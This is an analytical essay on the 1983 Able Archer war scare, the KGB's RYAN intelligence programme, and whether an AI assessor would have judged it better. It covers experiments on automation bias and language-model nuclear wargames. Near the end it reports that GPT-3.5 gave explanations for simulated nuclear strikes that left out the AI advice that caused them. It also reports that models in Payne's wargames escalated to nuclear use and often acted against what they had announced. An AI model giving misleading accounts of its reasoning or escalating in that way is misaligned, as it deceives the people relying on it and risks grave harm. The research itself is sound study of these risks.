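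If the Soviet Union had been preparing to strike first, Perroots's advice to wait would have left American aircraft unprepared on the ground. The CIA reviewers thought he had been right for the wrong reasons, and worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert. They wanted commanders to receive assessments from Washington in time, but the first national estimate came six months after the exercise. A faster assessment with the same reasoning would have supported his decision, though one that reported only the preparations for nuclear use might have changed it.

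### The documents that came and went

Historians have debated all this while new evidence was still being released. The board's report became public in 2015, after the National Security Archive had pressed for it for 12 years. It revealed that Perroots had written a memo. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the Archive sued for the memo in 2019. In February 2021 the State Department published a transcription of the memo in its official history, along with the CIA's comments.

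The Archive then asked for a copy of the original. The CIA refused, and a federal judge sided with the agency because it "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. Neither court ordered the State Department to withdraw what it had published, but the volume disappeared from the department's website. *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, from Reader Supported News, reports that the volume returned in January 2025 without 15 pages on Able Archer. An official told the Washington Post that the department had not been required to give public notice.

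On 14 November 2025 the Archive posted copies of the deleted material in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. The Archive believes this is the first time the department has removed from the series documents it had already declassified and published. The deletion does not make Perroots's memo less authentic or show that his fears were justified, since the government may simply want to protect how it collected the intelligence.

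The Archive added a CIA study that it had not published before, on how the Warsaw Pact expected a nuclear war to begin. The study describes a Soviet doctrine with a strong bias towards striking first, under which mistaking an exercise for an attack could have been catastrophic. The Archive reads the study as confirming a policy of launch on warning, which Podvig believes the Soviet Union had rejected. The study also leaves open how far the war scare was a real fear of imminent nuclear war and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used it for their own ends.

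### What counts as the right answer

The State Department's historians reached much the same conclusion, writing in the *Editorial Note* that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear on the basis of the available evidence". This could change if British intelligence's main report on the episode and most of the Soviet files, which are still secret, are released.

That makes it hard to mark an assessor's answers. NATO was not about to attack in November 1983, but there is no agreed answer on whether Soviet commanders feared that it might. An examiner would have marked "they were afraid" as wrong in 1984, based on the American estimate, but as right in 1990, based on the board's report.

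## Could a machine have read Soviet and NATO intentions better in 1983?

The KGB had already used a computer for part of this task. In the mid-1970s it developed a program to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. From 1979 it used the program to look for moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) that criticised the American estimates of 1984.

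### The KGB's number

The model reportedly held 40,000 elements, each weighted by importance. The elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

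The program set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. Its experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was down to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

A score like this measures strength, not intentions. It became a warning of attack only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it had decisive superiority. More data on harvests or missiles could not test that assumption. The United States had been much further ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and had not attacked, which should have counted against the assumption.

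The figures are poorly sourced. PFIAB qualifies many of the details with "reportedly", and censors have blacked out much of the sourcing. Jones and colleagues think the details probably came from the defector Oleg Gordievsky. If they are right, the 40,000 elements and all the scores may depend on the account of one man, who worked in London and was not part of the program.

Some other evidence suggests that a program of this kind existed. Fischer (1997) writes in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, that the KGB used one in early 1981 to produce an estimate that concluded the Soviet Union was in effect losing. An article that American officials circulated in November 1983 described a Soviet method for computerising the correlation of forces. Neither source confirms the scores. Gordievsky himself spoke of a large computer model in the Ministry of Defence, whereas PFIAB places the model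 in the KGB. There may have been two models, or someone may have confused the institutions.

It is also unclear whether the number influenced anyone. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on it, but PFIAB found no link to military plans and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans because of it. One passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the words before it are blacked out, so it is unclear whether this was a policy, a prediction or a rumour. PFIAB guessed, plausibly, that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

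### How RYAN collected its evidence

RYAN was also the name of the much larger effort to collect signs of an attack through KGB officers abroad. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference in May 1981 that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. A special institute inside the KGB had to produce the first reporting requirements by November, and some officers thought the requirements were bad because they were rushed.

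*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) summarises a standing order that Moscow sent its London office in February 1983. The order set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to watch the people and places involved in nuclear decisions, find possible evacuation sites, estimate how much blood the blood banks held and monitor the heads of churches and banks. KGB requirements for the United States also covered the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings.

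Some of this made sense, because a government that expects mass casualties will need blood, and NATO would have to consult its members before using nuclear weapons. Moscow therefore listed nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation for a strike, which it estimated would come seven to ten days after a preliminary decision. But hospitals also need blood in peacetime, and NATO practised nuclear consultations every year.

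According to PFIAB, none of the London officers who reported on politics and worked on RYAN believed that an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the office might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky, quoted by Jones, explained that officers had to "report alarming information" even if they doubted it. Moscow was then alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more of them.

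The best examples date from the spring of 1984. The London office cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise, marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. A junior officer who had been listening to the BBC sent another urgent message. Headquarters praised a report of a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. The reports normally named no specific source, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from secret information from an agent.

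Such a system can generate a lot of alarm when nothing is happening. If each of the twenty tasks in the London order had a 10% chance of turning up something suspicious in any peaceful fortnight, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. If officers sent only suspicious findings, Moscow would receive bad news in almost nine peaceful fortnights out of ten. If they also reported the eighteen or so tasks that turned up nothing, Moscow could learn that two suspicious findings in a fortnight are normal.

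The KGB's February 1983 order required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new. Headquarters had never asked for such negative reports before. The London office often failed to send them.

These stories come mostly from one office and probably from one defector. The East German files support the general picture, but most date from 1984 or later, and no RYAN report from November 1983 is available. Schaefer and colleagues think the full list of indicators makes the programme look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter version does. The programme had correctly identified, for instance, the aircraft from which an American president would run a nuclear war.

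### How fear became evidence

PFIAB describes a "self-reinforcing cycle". Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, so the KGB told its officers what such an attack would look like. Officers reported whatever matched the description to Moscow, where their reports looked like independent confirmation. A computer model could then turn the reports into a number, which would seem more objective than the fear that had started the search.

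The last step is the least certain. PFIAB writes that even harmless information from public sources entered the database, but admits that it did not know the model's individual data elements. Nobody can say, therefore, whether information about blood donors changed the Soviet score at all.

The best contemporary document suggests that the technology for RYAN was still unfinished in August 1984. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks that month between East German intelligence, whose foreign branch Wolf ran, and Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin was still describing the technology needed to send and evaluate RYAN reports in real time. He also warned that, in Soviet experience, badly designed computer projects might never be completed. Schaefer and colleagues attribute this warning to Wolf and treat it as East German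 scorn for Soviet computing, but the note records it as Shapkin's advice.

Shapkin also knew about some of RYAN's other weaknesses, including the risk of being deceived by the many Western measures that matched an indicator. The KGB gave its officers abroad assignments based on the full list of indicators but kept the list itself from them, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This might have stopped officers from repeating the list back to Moscow, but it would not have changed what headquarters praised.

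### An assessor in Moscow

Radar could have settled the September satellite alarm within minutes, but RYAN was looking for a decision to attack by a few Western leaders, which neither infrared sensors nor radar could detect. The leaders might not have made that decision yet, might reverse it, or might make it only because of something Moscow did.

Shapkin therefore wanted foreign intelligence to focus on learning of the political decision to attack, preferably from stolen documents, and to use the indicators where that was impossible. He pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without many of the expected preparations.

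The KGB's catalogue listed 292 indicators in five categories: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. East German intelligence thought 226 of them could be covered to some degree. Schaefer and colleagues match several indicators to Able Archer and the larger series of exercises around it. For comparison, the right-hand column below adds evidence that an exercise would be less likely to produce.

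| Sign in the KGB catalogue | What NATO did in autumn 1983 | Better evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale transfer of American forces by air | Flew thousands of soldiers to Europe under radio silence | Reinforcements that were not in the exercise plan |
| Preparation of protective gear against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Staff put on the gear during simulated chemical attacks | Distribution of gear to civilians |
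| Changes in communications, including orders to deploy nuclear weapons | Practised release procedures in a new message format | Live warheads leaving their storage sites |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the catalogue to 26 November 1984, after the KGB had watched Able Archer. The KGB could have added signs because it saw them during that exercise. Its institute had already filled seven binders with possible indicators by October 1983, but it is not clear how many of these signs the binders included.

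If a sign appears in 95% of attack preparations and 90% of exercises, its likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or 1.06. An assessor that had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to only 1.06 in 1,000. Ten independent signs of this kind would less than double the odds, but signs that all come from one exercise script are not independent.

A sign that was absent from 5% of attack preparations and 10% of exercises would be more useful when missing than when present, because its absence would halve the odds of an attack. Shapkin wanted to reduce the list to signs that had to be present before a surprise attack. That list would have been good for ruling an attack out, but a sign strongly suggests an attack only if it is rare in exercises, however common it is before attacks.

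President Reagan's schedule was better evidence that no attack was planned, since he was travelling through Asia from 8 to 14 November. A president who meant to start a nuclear war would probably have stayed closer to his command posts. One who wanted to hide his plans might have travelled anyway, which weakens the evidence but does not make it worthless.

With evidence this weak, the assessor's answer would depend almost entirely on the probability it started with. If it started at 1 in 1,000, the sign would leave the chance of an attack at about 0.1%. If it had instead learned a 20% estimate from the KGB, the sign would raise that to 21%.

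RYAN reports could have distorted the assessment far more. If the assessor received five alarming reports and doubled the odds of an attack for each one, the first figure would rise to about 3% and the second to 89%. But if officers would have sent those reports whether or not an attack was coming, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and neither figure should have changed. The assessor would have counted the leaders' fear twice, in the starting assumption and in the reports they had demanded.

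### An assessor on the NATO side

Because Western analysts knew that NATO was not about to attack, they found it harder to imagine that anyone in Moscow might think it was. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told PFIAB that he had found Soviet fear difficult to believe because he knew how preposterous an American first strike was. This mistake of assuming that an opponent sees the world as you do is called mirror-imaging.

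In a joint assessment dated 14 November 1983, the Pentagon and the CIA acknowledged "an implicit assumption" that Soviet assessments resembled American ones (National Security Archive, 2013). They added that Washington did not know what would convince Moscow that an American strike was imminent. Any program that relied on such studies for its picture of Soviet thinking would have had the same assumption built in.

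A program could have corrected some simpler errors. PFIAB found that analysts had assumed normal readiness in Soviet units they had no information about. This weakens the analysts' argument that only selected air units had gone on alert, since other units may have been on alert without their knowing. A program could have listed each unit as "on alert", "not on alert" or "unknown", and shown how much of the Soviet force was "unknown".

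A program could also have compared records of NATO's activities with records of Soviet reactions. American officials told PFIAB that they had been unable to match secret American operations with Soviet activity that might have been a response. Warsaw Pact spy services had changed their targets, and Washington knew something of this from double agents, but the information was never added to the list of key warning indicators. A program allowed to see both sets of records could easily have sorted the events by date.

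PFIAB wanted future estimates to give each scenario two weights, one for how likely it was and one for how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. The board's examples were that Moscow was spreading propaganda, that Kremlin factions were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, and that the leaders really feared a first strike. As an invented illustration, these could have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and the harm from wrongly rejecting them could be 1, 2 and 50. Multiplying each probability by its harm gives 0.6, 0.5 and 7.5, so the least likely explanation deserves the most attention.

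A machine can do this arithmetic instantly, but people would have to estimate the harm from each kind of error. PFIAB thought that wrongly believing the Soviets were afraid was unlikely to have raised the risk of war. That is true if the response is to make an exercise less provocative. But a commander who learns that frightened Soviet units are preparing nuclear weapons may instead arm his own aircraft and frighten them more. Perroots's commander considered arming his.

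### Would a modern AI have done better?

A modern language model could have read far more than any officer in 1983. In Moscow it might have combined RYAN reports with East German knowledge of the exercise script, the silence on NATO's real release circuits and Reagan's travel plans. The London reports omitted their sources, but the model might have overcome this by searching British newspapers, where it could have found that a cable "of strategic importance" repeated a published story.

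Whether a machine could have read Soviet and NATO intentions better depends on which documents people would have let it read. The KGB guarded its sources closely, and so did the Americans, whose report on nuclear preparations in Poland did not reach Perroots in time. A machine given only the RYAN cables would have had thousands of pages with the same bias.

A machine could also have compared the 1983 exercise with every earlier Able Archer. This would have shown that release messages, protective gear and simulated alerts were normally followed by a return to routine. Soviet observers seem to have recognised this themselves by 1987, when they reported that NATO had "simulated" the switch to war and practised nuclear consultations as part of that year's exercise.

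An attacker who wanted to hide behind an exercise would choose one that had always been harmless. Remembering past exercises also encourages the belief that things will continue as before. A CIA review panel studied failed intelligence estimates in December 1983 and found that each had involved a break with the past that at first looked unlikely. Able Archer 83 had new procedures, so a program would have had to decide whether they were improvements to a routine or signs of something else. Past exercises could show that the procedures were new, but not why NATO had changed them.

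A program has no career to protect, so unlike a KGB officer, it would not have written alarming reports to please the head of its office. But its makers could have recreated the problem by training it on the reports that headquarters praised. It would then have learned to rate information about blood donors as especially important, as headquarters did.

The strongest argument against a modern AI is that it would lack training data on intentions. An engineer can train a classifier on thousands of correctly labeled pictures of sunlight, but no one has a similar collection of verified intentions. For Able Archer, the official American assessments of 1984 and 1990 would have given a program opposite labels.

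A program could be tested on its predictions. The CIA panel wanted every estimate to list future developments that would change its conclusions. On 5 November, an assessor might have predicted that if Moscow was worried about Able Archer, Soviet aircraft would stand down when the exercise ended, but if Moscow was using the exercise for its own purposes, they would stay on alert or attack. By 11 November, the first explanation would have looked better. The test would not have distinguished real fear from routine caution or a show of alarm, because the aircraft could have stood down at the same time in all three cases.

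Inherited assumptions are easier to deal with than missing examples. An analyst could have asked a language model to assess the same evidence twice, once assuming that a stronger America would attack and once assuming it would not. If the estimated probability of attack fell from 89% to 3%, the reader would know that the assumption mattered more than anything NATO had done that week. This works only if someone thinks to vary the right assumption, and the KGB had built its whole model on the mistaken belief that a stronger America would attack.

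In Moscow, a modern assessor with its own access to the evidence would probably have judged an attack very unlikely, but one that relied on RYAN would probably have increased Soviet fear. On the NATO side, an assessor could have improved on the 1984 estimate by reporting that the Soviets might be afraid, that much of their force was unobserved, and that a NATO alert might look to them like the start of an attack. Perroots reached a similar practical conclusion on the morning of 5 November with much less information. The machine might have helped him most by giving him reasons to wait that would still have held when the report from Poland arrived.

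## Do people still doubt a machine that is usually right?

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he knew that Oko was flawed. An officer today might instead work with an automated assessor that has been right for years. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over evidence that contradicts it. If a good record strengthens this tendency, people will be worst at catching errors in the systems that governments trust most.

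*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might miss a real attack because the screen stayed blank. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output from the machine, such as a false report of an attack.

People can also trust software too much when it doesn't use AI. For example, faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People believed the program, even though it was much more likely that one program was wrong than that hundreds of shopkeepers had started stealing.

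### An experiment close to Petrov's position

*AI-nuclear integration*, a post by Tao on the EA Forum, summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested automation bias in a nuclear crisis. In a survey, 113 people judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They read 25 early-warning indicators, which ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. They then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first.

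Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated these assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. For one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched what happened all four times. For the other, the AI once rated a plainly low-risk situation as very dangerous.

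In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Experience with the AI | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| Wrong in one of the four | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The last column gives the only group sizes that fit both the percentages and the total of 113. With so few people, the true difference between the first two groups could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

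Still, it took strikingly little to win people's trust. An adviser that is wrong one time in five would get four answers right in a row about 41% of the time. The AI's assessment was also supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so it had no secret information that might have explained the disagreement. But more than two thirds of the group that had seen only good advice refused to strike. Some of them may have believed the AI and still thought a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war for nothing was too high.

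The experiment cannot show that participants deferred to the AI because it was a machine. Tao included no group with a human adviser, and acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have swayed people just as much. The participants' average age was also only 27, and 68% reported no relevant expertise. All the results in the table come from a single test scenario.

In a real crisis the effect could be smaller, because people would take more care over a decision that might kill millions, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because officers would be under far more stress, might have years of good experience with the assessor instead of four rounds, and could not check thousands of indicators themselves, whereas the participants had only 25 to check.

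### Learning from a failure

Tao concludes that one failure in training "inoculated" people against automation bias, and recommends training nuclear operators with simulated failures. The idea is promising, but the result has two other possible explanations.

People who had seen the AI fail launched about as often as people who had no AI at all. They may have learned to weigh its advice critically, or they may have stopped listening to it. To tell which, Tao would have needed to test them in another crisis, one in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that the indicators did not make obvious. If they had ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced too much trust in the AI with too little. Defense Secretary Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would have a similar effect.

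The AI also failed in much the same way in training and in the test, by exaggerating the danger of a mild situation. Operators who had practised on false alarms might not notice when an assessor overlooked a real attack. Nobody knows how long the lesson would last if years of accurate assessments followed.

### The same test on two language models

Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date, running each ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched a strike in the fifth crisis. After four rounds of good advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

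GPT-3.5's explanations were often misleading. For five of its nine launches, the explanation left out the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous, although GPT-3.5 had never launched on the same indicators without the advice. An officer who relied on such an explanation would have thought that the evidence supported a strike.

Across all five crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than people did. GPT-4 also launched more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after Tao corrected for multiple comparisons. In three crises, the models' average estimate of the danger was higher than people's. GPT-3.5 also tended to launch once its estimate of the chance of an attack rose above about 54%, compared with about 61% for people and GPT-4.

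Tao used only ten runs per condition and did not vary the wording of the instructions, so these numbers are not a reliable measure of either model, let alone of current ones. They do suggest that a second AI may be a poor check on the first if it can read the first one's conclusion. Tao recommends running such systems separately and training them differently, so that one system's mistake does not spread to the others.

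### Larger experiments with aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, in a much larger experiment with a less dramatic task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

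Unlike Tao's experiment, this one included a human adviser as well as an AI. Participants changed their answers more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested and trained. People can evidently defer to other people at least as readily as to machines, so some of the effect in Tao's experiment may have been ordinary trust in an adviser with a good record.

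Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what participants already knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this to mean that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

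How often people changed their answers does not support this by itself, because the most knowledgeable people followed the AI even less than the beginners did and could equally be called the most distrustful. The quality of the changes is better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy after the AI suggested a correction was around 50% for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with a lot.

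In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

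The cadets' better results are encouraging, but the comparison has problems. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right while the public got 52%, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a clear difference, but they could not show what caused it. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they also differ from the public in many other ways. They took the test three years after the public did, when people had had much more contact with AI. The cadets also had no experience of working many quiet night shifts with a system that was always right.

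The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting an empty assurance. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. Oko's "highest reliability" rating was the same kind of assurance, and Petrov was right to be suspicious of it.

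The West Point study also measured the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. In that case, the study would have counted a cadet as rejecting the AI's advice for keeping a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

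### Can a better machine make things worse?

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the West Point study quotes, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving an automated assessor could therefore do harm if people's vigilance declined faster than the assessor's errors.

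Tao's percentages can illustrate the trade-off, though they come mostly from amateurs and would be different for a real system. In 1,000 hypothetical crises with no attack coming, one AI wrongly reports an attack in 10. Its users have seen it fail and strike only 9.1% of the time, so they make 0.9 mistaken strikes. A more accurate AI wrongly reports an attack in only 4 crises, but its users have never seen it fail and strike 31.4% of the time. They make about 1.3 mistaken strikes, so the more accurate AI is more dangerous.

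If the better AI were wrong in fewer than about 3 crises, it would be safer than the first one even with its trusting users. If training kept those users as careful as the first AI's users, an AI that was wrong in 4 crises would lead to fewer than 0.4 mistaken strikes. The experiments show that a government cannot assume its officers will keep catching errors at the same rate after it improves the machine, but they don't show that governments should prefer unreliable machines.

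Petrov resembled the participants who had seen the AI fail, and as an engineer he also understood why the system might be wrong. Even if Oko had worked perfectly for years, he would have had reason to doubt the alarm, because starting a war with only five missiles would still have seemed strange. But the participants who trusted Tao's AI also had good reasons for doubt, and nearly a third of them launched anyway.

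The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, thinks an officer today could be considerably less willing than Petrov to question the machine. That seems likely for an officer who knows the system only by its good record, but nobody has tested it experimentally on serving warning officers. Even officers who doubt a warning may have to respond to it, because procedures can require a response, as they did in June 1980.

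### When the people are wrong

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in the Cuban missile crisis, the Petrov alarm and Able Archer, a person showed better sense than the doctrine of the day, and that an AI trained on that doctrine might have chosen war. But these cases are famous because people judged well in them, so they are little evidence of how often human judgement fails. The commentary also compares some of the best human decisions of the Cold War with a badly designed machine. It concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps doing better than some humans.

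The best-known opposing case is from July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed nearly 300 people. According to the 2024 paper by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's automated air-defence system, AEGIS, correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

The crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, there had been warnings of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data accordingly.

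It is less clear whether the crew distrusted AEGIS. The 2024 paper says only that they did not seem to recognise the information, while the West Point study cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's information. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A clearer display, or a program that warns people when their reports contradict the radar, would help those who overlook correct data, but people who see the data and refuse to believe it need a reason to trust the system.

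The US Army made the opposite mistake in 2003 with Patriot, an air-defence system that works much like AEGIS. The Navy emphasised decisions by its sailors, several of whom would work on identifying a single radar contact. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode and trained its operators with rote drills. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was not fully automatic, and a person confirmed the attack on a target that the system had wrongly identified.

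Having a person in control did not prevent either disaster. An officer who had learned only to distrust the assessor would have been better prepared than the Patriot operators, but no better prepared than the Vincennes crew, who needed to doubt their own judgement more. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) makes a similar point about nuclear crises, in which uncertainty, missing information and the gravity of the consequences can distort people's judgement.

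### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. The idea had come up over five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes the principle as AI never replacing human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, and sees a growing international consensus behind it.

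The agreement is valuable because it rules out a machine that fires by itself. But it covers the decision to launch, not the assessment of the warning that leads to it. In Tao's experiment, all 15 people who launched a strike after the AI recommended one would have complied with the agreement, because a human made each decision. A president who launched after three minutes, with no evidence except an attack warning on a screen, would also comply.

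Messmer wants all nuclear-armed states to adopt the agreement, or at least to declare individually that they will not use AI in launch decisions. Brookings would extend the agreement to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, since those could also start a nuclear war. Both proposals would broaden the agreement without making the human decision better informed.

Other commitments deal with automation bias directly. The US State Department published the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries supported it by October 2024. It covers military AI in general and is not a treaty. States have also been negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and a provisional text from May 2025 mentions automation bias.

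| Commitment | What it asks of people |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US military policy | Humans oversee the use of force |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Personnel who use or approve military AI understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge its output in context, and have training to reduce automation bias |
| Provisional UN text on autonomous weapons, May 2025 | States take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" |

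The UN wording is the most demanding because a state could detect the bias only by testing its operators. But the wording is provisional, and the negotiations concern conventional weapons, not nuclear warning systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts who met in February 2026 still saw significant room for policy on AI in nuclear command and control.

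The training clause in the Political Declaration fits the experiments best, but a lecture on the limits of AI might satisfy it. A stricter version would require exercises in which warning officers work with an automated assessor that is usually right but occasionally, without notice, reports a false attack or misses a real one. Examiners would count how many false alarms the officers accepted and how many real attacks they dismissed.

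## How do language models judge nuclear crises?

In June 1980 SAC's crews started their engines although officers doubted the warning. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before responding, even if they had believed a warning. Judging whether a warning is true is separate from deciding how to respond, and a language model could get one right and the other wrong. Most published experiments test only the response. They put a model in charge of a country, or have it advise one, and record how far it escalates.

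A model's response to a warning gives little information about how likely it rated an attack. Suppose that readying bombers does 1 unit of harm if the warning is false, and that failing to ready them does 50 units if it is real. Readying them is then the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A model that put the chance at 3% and a model that put it at 90% would both ready the bombers. An experimenter who recorded only their choices would not notice that the first model had rated the warning as probably false.

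No published study appears to have given current models the data from the 1979 or 1983 false alarms and asked whether an attack was under way. Tao's small test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer than most because the models had to estimate the chance of an attack from a list of indicators, but the crises were imaginary.

### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play invented nations in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

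*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they had to simulate a discussion among the players or only state what the team would do.

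A two-move game is too short to show how a model treats an opponent that has bluffed before. Later studies compared models' announcements with their actions, had the models advise real nuclear-armed states, and tested them in other languages.

### Payne's 21 games

The most detailed of the later studies is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself. They led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while State Beta had the larger army and a leader described as unpredictable.

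On each turn, a model assessed the situation, including its own abilities and its opponent's, and then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. For scoring, Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models did not see these values.

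The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the action was accidental.

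| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent's action | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

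No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of actions.

### What the 95% figure means

Press accounts have quoted a figure of 95% from this study, some for nuclear signalling and others for nuclear use. Payne gives that figure for both. In 95% of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in 95% at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon or went further. Each figure comes to 20 of the 21 games. The exception for nuclear use must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

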